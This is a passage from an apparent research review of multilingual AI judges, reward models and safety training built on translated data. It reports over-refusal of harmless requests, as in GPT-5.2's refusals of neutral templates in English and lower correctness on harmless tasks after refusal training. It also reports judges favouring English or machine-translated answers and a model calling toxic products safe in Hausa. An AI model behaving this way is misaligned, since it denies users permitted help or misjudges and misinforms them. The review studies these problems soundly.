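Better data explains only part of that rise. Most of the disagreements concerned safety pairs in which an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated labels to fit what the safety pairs are meant to test. The later figures therefore measure agreement with speakers who had learned the test's rules, and are weaker evidence of what speakers would prefer without instruction. One Indonesian prompt asks about preparing valerian or kava for anxiety,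 and a reader could reasonably prefer either of the two responses, a refusal or a set of instructions. Gureja and colleagues found some cases in which a speaker's preference reversed the English one, but they did not test cultural differences systematically.

A separate part of M-RewardBench asks scorers to choose the better of two translations between English and German or Chinese, with human ratings as the standard. For translations from English to German, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time when choosing between the best and worst of five, but only 61% of the time when choosing between two of the middling ones. A judge of that generation could recognize a bad translation but was unreliable at choosing between two decent ones.

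### Newer scores and a test with native data

More recently, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of CM-Align, tested a range of models on RewardBench, M-RewardBench and MM-Eval in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. MM-Eval covers 18 languages and relies mainly on data from native speakers. It contains two kinds of pair that a translated English test lacks. One requires knowledge of the language, such as telling apart words that sound the same, and the other tests whether a scorer detects a response slipping into another language.

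| Scorer | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.7% | 88.8% | 76.3% |
| mR3 8B | 90.1% | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| DIBJudge 8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The last three are models trained specifically to score responses, and DIBJudge is the team's own. None of the six loses more than three points between English and the translated test. Some of the apparently rapid progress since 2024 must come from differences in how the two groups ran the test, because Gureja and colleagues measured drops of 2.8 to 6.0 points for GPT-4o, depending on the category, whereas here it loses only 0.2 points on average.

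The lower scores on MM-Eval don't by themselves show that translated tests are too easy. MM-Eval is harder even in English, where GPT-4o scores 78.5%. One category can also dominate the average. Nemotron gets 95.6% of the safety pairs right but only 38.3% of the reasoning pairs, which is worse than guessing. A fairer comparison looks at how far each model falls below its own English score on each test, in languages that both tests cover:

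| Language | GPT-4o, M-RewardBench | GPT-4o, MM-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Flash, M-RewardBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.5 points | 8.0 points | 1.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Korean | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Russian | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Vietnamese | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

These languages look almost as easy as English on the translated test but clearly harder on MM-Eval. One explanation is that translated Arabic stays close enough to the English original for a model trained mostly on English to judge it well. Another is that MM-Eval uses different prompts in each language, so its Arabic pairs may be harder than its English ones. The pattern is weaker for Qwen3 8B, which loses about five points in Korean on both tests. The published averages weight categories slightly differently in English and in the other languages, so differences of a few tenths of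 a point mean little. Until someone builds a parallel test from native material, a high M-RewardBench score is good evidence of accuracy on translated pairs and weaker evidence of accuracy on text originally written in these languages.

Detecting the wrong language remained hard for every model. On the MM-Eval pairs that test this, DIBJudge had the best score at 74.2%, and GPT-4o scored 65.4%. This is a practical problem for preference training because answers in the wrong language can be common, as they were in the experiments with Llama 3 8B.

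### Measuring a preference for translations

Zhang and colleagues use the term "translationese bias" for a judge's tendency to prefer machine-translated text to human text. They measured it with Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, in 30 languages, ten each with large, moderate and small amounts of digital text. For each of 200 items per language, the judge compared a human version with a machine version that NLLB made by back-translation. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first or second position.

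The measure, bias severity, ignores items on which the judge changed its mind when the order changed:

severity = (items where it chose the machine version in both orders) / (items where it chose the same version in both orders)

Suppose a judge is consistent on 150 of the 200 items and chooses the machine version in 90 of those 150. Its severity is 90/150, or 0.6. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5, and one that always chose the human version would score 0.

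Leaving out the inconsistent items can make a slight preference look stronger. Suppose a judge picks the machine version 55% of the time, independently in each order. It picks the machine version in both orders in 0.55² = 30.25% of cases and the human version in both orders in 0.45² = 20.25%. With the rest left out, severity is 30.25/50.5, again about 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI judges systematically favour machine translations over human writing, especially in low-resource languages. GPT-4o showed minimal bias in the languages with the most text and much more in those with the least.

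Calling the Belebele text "human writing" is misleading, because its creators wrote the questions in English about English passages, and human translators produced the other versions. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) cite it as an example of a translated test in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the human side may be a high-quality translation. Outside English, the judge therefore compared a professional translation with a machine's reworking of it. Preferring the machine version would be a fault if the professional translation were better, but it wouldn't show that the judge prefers translations to text a speaker wrote from scratch. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the human version is better, without asking speakers.

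### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI judges favour text that is easy for them to predict and text whose internal representations resemble those of English. Both preferences are plausible in models trained mostly on English and then on translated or synthetic examples.

To measure resemblance, the team compared a text's internal representation with the average representation of English text, using cosine similarity at every layer of the model. To measure predictability, they used surprisal, the average negative log-probability of the text's T tokens given an English translation of it:

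surprisal(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | English version, earlier tokens)

If the machine version has a surprisal of 1.5 and the human version 2.0, the ratio is 0.75, which means the machine version is more predictable. This ratio tended to be low when a judge chose the machine version.

The evidence on resemblance to English is less clear. The paper's main text reports that the machine version won more often when it was closer to English than the human version was, but an appendix describes the opposite correlation for a measure with the same name. The result on predictability is clearer, but it is also a correlation. Fluent, accurate sentences are often predictable, so a judge could be choosing them for their fluency and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data.

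### Hiding the signs of translation from the judge

DIBJudge is an attempt to keep these cues out of the verdict. During training, the system turns its input into two representations. The judge sees only the first, which has to contain what it needs to compare the responses. The second is there to absorb signs of translation, and the finished judge doesn't use it. Training minimizes four losses together, with β, γ and λ setting their relative weights:

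L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_separate

L_task penalizes wrong verdicts. L_compress penalizes information in the first representation beyond what the verdict requires. L_bias trains the second representation on the two suspected cues, by making it match back-translated text and predict how probable the text is. L_separate penalizes correlation between the two representations, to keep the second's information about translation out of the first.

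The separation seems to have worked. A simple classifier could tell human from machine text 96.1% of the time using only the second representation, but 50.3% of the time using the first, which is no better than guessing. Using the representations of a judge with ordinary fine-tuning, it was right 82.4% of the time. DIBJudge also outscored mR3 8B, which used the same base model and training data, by 2.8 points on M-RewardBench and 2.2 on MM-Eval. The MM-Eval gain is more reassuring because that benchmark isn't limited to translated pairs.

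A judge that can't recognize translated text won't favour it for being translated, but it may also be unable to reward a response for sounding natural. DIBJudge should push b in the formula for translation as a cue towards zero, but a developer who wants to train translationese out of a model needs a judge with b below zero, which scores translationese lower.

### What Aya and XL-Sum add

The team also ran the bias test on Aya, a set of questions and answers from fluent speakers, and XL-Sum, a set of summaries from the BBC's news sites in many languages. The human text in both is much closer to native data than Belebele's. However, the published per-language figures cover only a variant in which the machine version also contains an error, such as a false health claim. A competent judge should choose the human version every time, so severity should be close to 0.

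| Test | Judge | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Untuned | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Belebele | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Belebele | DIBJudge | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| Aya | Untuned | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| Aya | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.103 | 0.138 | 0.266 |
| Aya | DIBJudge | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.164 |
| XL-Sum | Untuned | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |
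| XL-Sum | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| XL-Sum | DIBJudge | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.069 |

All the averages are far below 0.5, so the judges usually chose the correct human version. They made more mistakes in low-resource languages, which could reflect a bias toward translations or weak ability in those languages. A judge that chose at random because it couldn't interpret Yoruba would score about 0.5, close to the untuned model's 0.472 on Aya's Yoruba answers.

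The paper's examples add to this doubt. In the Chinese examples for Aya and XL-Sum, the faulty version keeps the human wording and changes only the facts. A judge that chose it would be missing a factual error rather than favouring translationese. If the rest of the data look like this, the Aya and XL-Sum figures mainly measure how well judges catch factual errors.

DIBJudge makes judges more accurate, and it lowered severity in all nine groups relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The proportional reduction was smallest in low-resource languages, where developers depend most on translated data. On Belebele, severity fell by about 84% in high-resource languages but only 17% in low-resource ones. The paper's summary describes the improvements as strongest in low-resource settings, which doesn't match these figures.

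### What models find likely: a Swedish test

Kunz and colleagues looked for the same tendency without asking a model to judge the translations. They collected 600 English film and television subtitles, each with Swedish translations by GPT-5 and the small translation system OPUS-MT, and a more idiomatic alternative by a native-speaking annotator. The annotator picked lines where OPUS-MT's version showed signs of translationese. For example, OPUS-MT translated "It's got good bones", said about a house, as "Den har bra ben", which refers to literal bones or legs. The annotator's alternative, "Den har bra stomme", refers to the building's frame.

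The researchers computed the average log-probability per token that each model assigned to each version, and counted how often the human version scored higher. The 16 models ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Swedish sentence alone | After the English sentence and a request to translate it |
|---|---|---|
| Human version scored above OPUS-MT | 46.0–58.3% | 32.2–48.7% |
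| Human version scored above GPT-5 | 40.3–47.3% | 24.2–36.0% |

The models showed almost no preference for the human version even when the alternative was obviously flawed, and when they were shown the English sentence, every model chose the literal version more than half the time. Adding the preceding lines of dialogue helped somewhat, but only the largest model ever chose the human version clearly more than half the time. AI judges may be affected too, since a pipeline that shows its judge the English original as a reference could pull it towards literal wording. This is still a guess, because it has not been tested on judges' actual verdicts.

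The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence of bias, because the second annotator judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%, so a model's preference for it was often defensible. The result also casts doubt on any test that assumes the human version is better, including DIBJudge's.

Training on more Swedish text seems to help. AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B, which was further pretrained on Scandinavian text, preferred the human version to OPUS-MT's in 56.7% of cases, against 47.8% for the original Llama. The gap was much wider on an older set of pairs from a book about translation-influenced Swedish. Where both sentences had the same length and annotators agreed that the idiomatic one was clearly better, the Swedish model preferred it 81.3% of the time and the original Llama 56.7%.

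After instruction tuning, the Swedish model's score on those pairs fell to 59.0%. Translated instruction data, which Kunz and colleagues note are common in languages like Swedish, could produce such a fall, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Gemma 3 12B's score also fell, from 71.1% to 59.9%, while the scores of the original Llama and EuroLLM 9B rose slightly.

Unlike DPO's score, these probabilities describe the model before preference training, when a small multilingual model may already be biased towards translated phrasing.

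### Judges that favour English answers

In some pipelines the two responses are in different languages, either by design or because the model replied in the wrong one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on such comparisons. They used 11,478 questions from MMMLU, a professional translation of the MMLU exam into 14 languages. Each judge chose between the correct answer and one wrong answer, with instructions to ignore the answers' language.

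When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of digital text in each language doesn't explain this ranking alone, because judges did better in Italian than in Japanese and Chinese, which have more text. The accuracy gap with English was small in mathematics and engineering and large in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Translating the answers generally reduced accuracy more than translating the question.

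Zhou and colleagues then paired an English answer with one in another language and compared judges' accuracy when the English answer was correct with their accuracy when it was wrong. A judge with no language preference should be about equally accurate in both cases. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was the English one. When the question was in the other language, the judges' preferences differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a judge trained for multilingual use, favoured the language of the question. The team tested GPT-5.1 with only one order of the answers to save money, so a preference for the first or second answer could distort its result.

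This bias differs from a preference for translations, because a judge that favours English answers in MMMLU is favouring the originals over their translations. A preference for text close to English could explain both findings, but neither study tested them together.

Predictability explained only part of the preference for English. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between how much more predictable one answer was and how strongly the judge preferred it was about 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude, or 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the answer's language to a regression on predictability improved the fit, most of all for Yoruba. The measurement is noisy because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite each answer in the judge's own style before the researchers could compute its probability. Still, the result suggests that making translated text more fluent would not remove all of a judge's language bias.

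A judge that favours English can directly harm preference training. If a Russian prompt gets one answer in English and one in Russian, the judge may label the English answer as chosen. Telling the judge to require answers in the user's language, as in the GPT-4 comparisons for the language-imbalance method, is a sensible safeguard, but MM-Eval shows that judges often miss a change of language.

### Scores that mean different things in different languages

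A reward model can have high pairwise accuracy in two languages and still score equivalent responses differently. Suppose it gives the better of two English responses a 7 and the worse a 5, and gives accurate Swahili translations of them an 8 and a 6. It ranks both pairs correctly. However, if a developer keeps only responses that score above 5.5, the worse response stays in the Swahili data but not in the English data.

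*Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found large, systematic shifts of this kind in both AI judges and reward models. Pairwise accuracy can't detect a shift that raises both responses' scores equally, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

A later version of the work, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), tested how this affects filtering. For each scorer and type of task, it set one threshold at the median score and counted how many responses passed in each language. Pass rates differed greatly between languages and tended to be higher for lower-resource ones, even though pairwise accuracy was often above 90% or 95%.

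Even a moderate shift in scores between languages affects how much data passes a filter. If scores in two languages are normally distributed with the same spread, but one language averages half a standard deviation higher, a threshold that accepts 50% of responses in the lower-scoring language accepts 69% in the higher-scoring one. A developer would end up with more data in the higher-scoring language, and the extra examples would be the weaker ones.

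Studies disagree on the direction of the shift. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, the opposite of what *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports. The models and tasks differed, and two effects may compete. A judge may penalize unfamiliar text, lowering scores, or miss faults it would detect in English, raising them. A developer therefore can't correct the shift with a general rule and has to measure it for the scorer in use.

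AI judges can give inconsistent verdicts across languages even without a threshold. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

How much a score shift between languages matters depends on how the pipeline uses the scores. Best-of-n is safe if all n answers are in one language, because the shift affects them equally. The same is true when a developer chooses the best and worst answers to one prompt, as the Apertus team did. But if a reward model scores French half a point higher than German, that difference can decide which answer is chosen in a pair that mixes the two languages. The shift can also distort results when a developer filters a multilingual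 collection with one threshold or averages raw scores to compare a model's quality across languages.

Keeping the same percentage of responses in every language, say the top 30%, removes a constant shift in scores but assumes that the responses are equally good in every language. If the model writes much worse Yoruba than Spanish, the top 30% in Yoruba will include answers too poor to train on, and the fixed percentage will hide the difference in quality. A better method is to have speakers of each language rate a sample of responses and to set that language's threshold to match their standard, but this requires the human judgments that developers use AI judges to avoid. Doğruöz et al. (2026) surveyed how language-processing papers use AI judges in multilingual and low-resource settings, and warn that adequate human validation is often missing in these settings.

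## Training models to refuse with translated safety data

Refusal training should teach a model to recognize harmful requests in the words speakers use, decline them in appropriate language, and keep answering harmless ones. Translated safety data can undermine each aim, even when most translations are accurate.

Translation adds no local context, so the translated data lack regional slang, mixed languages and dangers specific to a place. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa. An English dataset is unlikely to mention those products, so translating it better would not help.

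A mistranslation can also make a harmful prompt harmless but leave it paired with a refusal. If the MultiJail error that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" appeared in a training set, it would teach a model to refuse to explain how to warm up a car. If 2% of 10,000 harmful prompts changed in this way, the model would train on 200 refusals of harmless requests.

Refusals are a weak point in translated safety data because they are repetitive. A machine translator may render "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" the same way thousands of times, and if that translation is stiff or overly formal, it can become the model's standard reply. Some models don't refuse in the language of the prompt. In one test, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2% of harmful prompts in each of 12 languages, but fewer than 1% of its replies to German prompts were in German. It almost always gave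 the same English sentence, which is little use to someone who asked about self-harm and doesn't read English.

Training on ambiguous refusals can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment that trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Leaving ambiguous refusals in the training data raised the rate of unsafe responses under attack by up to 16.6 percentage points, and filtering them out reduced the increase.

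### An early experiment with translated data

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether translated alignment data could make a model safer in low-resource languages. They used NLLB to translate HH-RLHF, Anthropic's English dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the preferred answers in all ten languages, then trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

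| Model | Unsafe-response rate, high-resource | Unsafe-response rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before alignment | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own Llama 2 Chat 7B | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the others. Reinforcement learning then undid much of the improvement, probably because the reward model was poor. It picked the better response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing.

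Shen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the shortage of text in low-resource languages in pretraining. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this shortage from that of bad translation, because NLLB produced all the non-English training data and there was no native data for comparison. NLLB also translated the test prompts, and translated the answers into English for GPT-4 to classify. The unsafe-response rate leaves out irrelevant answers. After fine-tuning, only 28.2% of answers in the low-resource languages were relevant, so the 70.6% rate covers a small part of the model's output.

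To support their explanation, the team fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pretraining. Its unsafe-response rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary Llama 2. But the rate fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the gap between the two groups. The study is still good evidence that machine-translating an English preference dataset was not enough for a model of that generation.

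### RefusEU

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) relied much less on translation to build RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. They started with seeds in Polish (crime categories, writing styles and instructions for generating prompts) and translated them with DeepL. Open models then wrote harmful prompts directly in each language. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers, so the text was neither written by native speakers nor translated line by line.

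A pair passed the filter only if two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, both classified the prompt as harmful and the refusal as safe, and at least one classified the other answer as unsafe. More than 4,000 pairs per language passed, of which 2,889 went into the training set and 1,400 into the test set.

A researcher then checked 100 pairs per language by reading machine translations into English. All 1,200 chosen responses were safe refusals. The rejected response was dangerous in 96% of the Polish pairs but only 57% of the German ones. Both responses were therefore safe in many German pairs, and from these the model learned to prefer an explicit refusal to a harmless evasion.

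Reading the refusals in English translation also hides unnatural wording. One published Slovak refusal begins "Omlouvám sa", which combines the Czech verb for "apologize" with a Slovak pronoun. The usual Slovak is "Ospravedlňujem sa", but the English translation, "I am sorry", doesn't show the difference. Generating text directly in a language therefore doesn't guarantee that a refusal will sound natural.

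The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with DPO on different combinations of languages. Other developers had already removed the refusal behaviour from the starting versions of both models. The table shows average unsafe-response rates. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

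| Training data | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six higher-resource languages (17,334 pairs) | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All except English (31,779 pairs) | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All 12, balanced (34,668 pairs) | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

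English-only training left the 70B model with serious gaps, including unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Balanced training nearly closed these gaps, but it used 12 times as many pairs, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than more languages.

The 8B model showed the opposite pattern. In the six lower-resource languages, it gave fewer unsafe answers after English-only training than after balanced training, although the paper's text describes balanced data as best for both model sizes. The 8B model also did better with English-only training on RTP-LX, a separate toxicity test, where its unsafe-response rate in these languages was 0.42%, compared with 2.16% after balanced training.

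This may be partly because the small model often replied in a different language from the prompt. After English-only training, it answered in the prompt's language only about half the time for the lower-resource languages and 23% of the time for Slovak. An English refusal of a Slovak prompt counts as safe, so switching to English can lower the measured unsafe-response rate. The 70B model almost always replied in the prompt's language.

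Balanced training did not solve this problem for the 8B model either. The model replied in French to only 22% of French prompts, down from 98% before training, even though its training data contained thousands of French refusals. The cause is unclear.

The 8B model's single-language runs make a fairer comparison because each used the same number of pairs. In seven of the 11 other languages, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after training in English than after training in the test language. In Latvian, the rates were 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. In French, German, Czech and Slovenian, training in the test language worked better. Latvian training also transferred poorly to English, where 35% of prompts still got unsafe answers. The poor transfer might be due to the model's weak Latvian or to the quality of the Latvian pairs, since the rejected answer was dangerous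 in only 63% of those checked.

RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The researchers did not test over-refusal, but they had an AI judge rate answers to harmless tasks such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. After balanced training, the 70B model's average correctness score in the six lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5, while its fluency score rose in five of them. Fluent refusals of harmless tasks would produce this pattern, but other mistakes could too. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, but such a test would probably not show whether the model had started refusing to write requests or give opinions.

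### Adding translations to English safety data

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared training on English alone with training on English plus translations. They translated harmful English requests and their safe answers into the other training languages. Their method fine-tunes less than 1% of a model's parameters, chosen because they appear to support refusal. The table shows average unsafe-response rates over several languages on AdvBench-x and MultiJail, two multilingual sets of harmful prompts.

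| Model and test | English data only | English and translated data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Adding translations helped in all four cases, and helped Qwen3 most on MultiJail. The paper gives Qwen3's original rate on that test as 15.17% in one place and 28.11% in another, so it is unclear whether English-only training made Qwen3 better or worse.

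Miao and colleagues conclude that refusal does not transfer reliably without supervision in the target languages. Their translated data was clearly better than none, but the experiment included no native data, so it can't show whether native data would have worked better. Supervision in other languages can also help. When the team left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and tested the model on that language, the average unsafe-response rate still dropped by 3.0 percentage points on AdvBench-x, to 0.66%, and by 6.2 points on MultiJail, to 3.87%.

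These results seem to conflict with those for the 8B model in RefusEU, which did worse with more languages, but the experiments differed in many ways. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already refuse and included languages far from English, such as Bengali and Swahili, whereas Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to restore refusal in European languages. The choice of which parameters to update also mattered, since updating all of Qwen3's parameters left an unsafe-response rate of 24.48% on MultiJail, almost three times the rate with the targeted method. A developer can't infer from either study alone how many languages a given model needs.

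Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal. On XSTest's harmless prompts, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. XSTest is in English, and the paper doesn't mention translating it. The multilingual part of the check used ordinary exam questions, which the models refused less than 1% of the time. Few questions about chemistry or history sound dangerous, so they are a weak test of over-refusal. The effect on borderline requests in Swahili or Bengali remains unknown.

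### Over-refusal in English but not Swahili

Over-refusal can also disappear when the language changes. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and in Swahili. They built the sentences by combining 50 neutral templates, such as "A [group] is known for...", with descriptions of people by race, religion, age and other characteristics, and used Google Translate for the Swahili versions.

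GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English (3.4%) and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this is probably that group's share of the 169 refusals, since 17.8% of the 50 prompts about Black people would be 8.9 prompts. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of those 50 prompts.

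Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the templates do not request harmful content. That label is reasonable for "If a [group] was successful, people would think...", which is about what others believe, but more debatable for "A [group] tends to...", which invites a stereotype. GPT-5.2 did not refuse these templates in Swahili, yet an AI judge found stereotypes in 44.8% of its Swahili completions, close to the 43.4% in English. This suggests that refusals were not the model's main way of avoiding stereotypes in English.

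The researchers suggest that specific English words trigger the refusals. They state that the difference in refusals is independent of translation quality, but they didn't test this, and Swahili speakers found systematic errors in the prompts. One was a literal translation of "mixed-race" in place of the usual word, "chotara". Errors like this seem unlikely to explain a complete absence of refusals across 4,900 prompts, but testing prompts originally written in Swahili would settle the question. Little is known about GPT-5.2's safety data, so the result can't be attributed to translated training data.

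Whether over-refusal is higher in English or in other languages depends on the model. In the tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B over-refused more in the other languages than in English. Developers therefore can't treat over-refusal measured in English as an upper or lower limit for other languages.

### Safety classifiers trained on translations

Guard models give a more direct comparison of translated and natural training data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million were machine translations from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and kept their original labels. The other 430,000 were real conversations between people and chatbots, labelled by GPT-4o.

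To check the translated labels, speakers of the 16 languages other than English read 50 items each, with three people per item. The majority labels for the English and translated versions agreed very closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the same people labelled both versions and may have repeated their first answers. They agreed with one another much less (0.46), so many items were open to dispute even before translation.

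Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of the classifiers on only one kind of data. The first two tests in the table use the F1 score, which is high when a classifier catches most unsafe items without flagging many safe ones. The third uses recall, the share of unsafe items caught. Each cell shows results for classifiers based on Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B.

| Training data | WildGuardMix test items in 17 languages, F1 | Four outside safety and toxicity sets, F1 | Patronus AI collection, recall |
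|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 85.0 and 84.3 | 74.6 and 73.9 | 79.8 and 77.1 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 and 63.1 | 74.6 and 75.4 | 82.3 and 85.8 |
| Both | 83.8 and 83.4 | 74.9 and 73.9 | 81.3 and 77.3 |

Translated training data had a large advantage on the first test, but the test items were translated from the same English dataset. On the outside test sets, real conversations did as well or better with less than a third as many examples. The recall results on Patronus are weaker evidence than the F1 scores, because a classifier that flags too much can still have high recall. Real conversations lost their advantage with a half-billion-parameter classifier, which did worse on all three tests when trained only on them.

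The Qwen-based PolyGuard caught only 46% of the toxic Thai tweets in the Patronus collection, even though Thai was one of its training languages. It caught 65% of the toxic Ukrainian texts, without any training in Ukrainian, and 84% of the Portuguese ones. The low Thai score can't be attributed entirely to translation, because tweets differ from the chatbot conversations PolyGuard was trained on, and their annotators may have defined toxicity differently. Still, the Thai result is a reason not to rely on PolyGuard's score on translated tests.

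PolyGuard did much better in an independent test in Polish. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) had models generate prompts and answers in Polish rather than translate them from another language, and people then corrected Llama Guard's safety labels. On a test set of 900 items, the Qwen-based PolyGuard scored 0.924 out of 1 on macro F1, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe items, while the original Llama Guard 3 scored 0.840.

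The team also trained its own classifiers, first on 6,487 of the Polish examples and then with about 143,500 more, mostly translated. HerBERT is a small model built for Polish.

| Classifier and training data | Ordinary Polish text | Polish text with typos and other noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Polish examples | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3, with the added data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| HerBERT, Polish examples | 0.927 | 0.913 |
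| HerBERT, with the added data | 0.935 | 0.879 |

The added data helped Llama Guard on both tests. HerBERT did almost as well with the Polish examples alone, and the extra data made it worse on noisy text, which may be closer to what people type. The Polish training examples had an advantage because they came from the same process as the test data. Even so, the results suggest that a classifier that already handles the language well can get most of its performance from a few thousand examples in that language with labels checked by people.

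The evidence on whether filtering translations helps is mixed. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from PolyGuard's training data, it had opposite effects on the Qwen and Ministral versions. They suggest that some awkward text may prepare a classifier for the messy writing in toxicity tests. For preference data, by contrast, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

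Joshi et al. (2025) developed CultureGuard to supply the cultural context that literal translation leaves out. According to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues, Joshi et al. used language models to create a culturally grounded safety dataset, filtered it with a safety classifier and had native speakers validate it. They then trained a guard model on 386,000 samples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. On non-English benchmarks, it outperformed models trained on translated English data. The review does not report how large the improvement was or whether speakers wrote the test items, so the result may not hold for harmful requests in speakers' own words.

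The clearest reported case of harm from translated training data involves LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore. Its developers added local harm categories and examples in Singlish, a local variety of English that mixes in words from other languages. In the review's account, adding naively translated data lowered the classifier's performance. Singlish is especially hard to cover with translated data because a standard Malay or Chinese version of an English sentence contains none of the mixing that the classifier needs to learn.

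## Testing refusal with translated prompts

Researchers usually test refusal in several languages by translating a set of harmful English prompts, giving every version to a model and comparing the unsafe-response rates. If a model answers 5% of the English prompts unsafely and 15% of the Swahili ones, its safety training may work less well in Swahili, but the difference could also arise because translation changed the meaning of some prompts or because an AI judge misread Swahili answers. The test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that barely understands Swahili will give many useless answers, which count as safe.

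### Splitting the difference into parts

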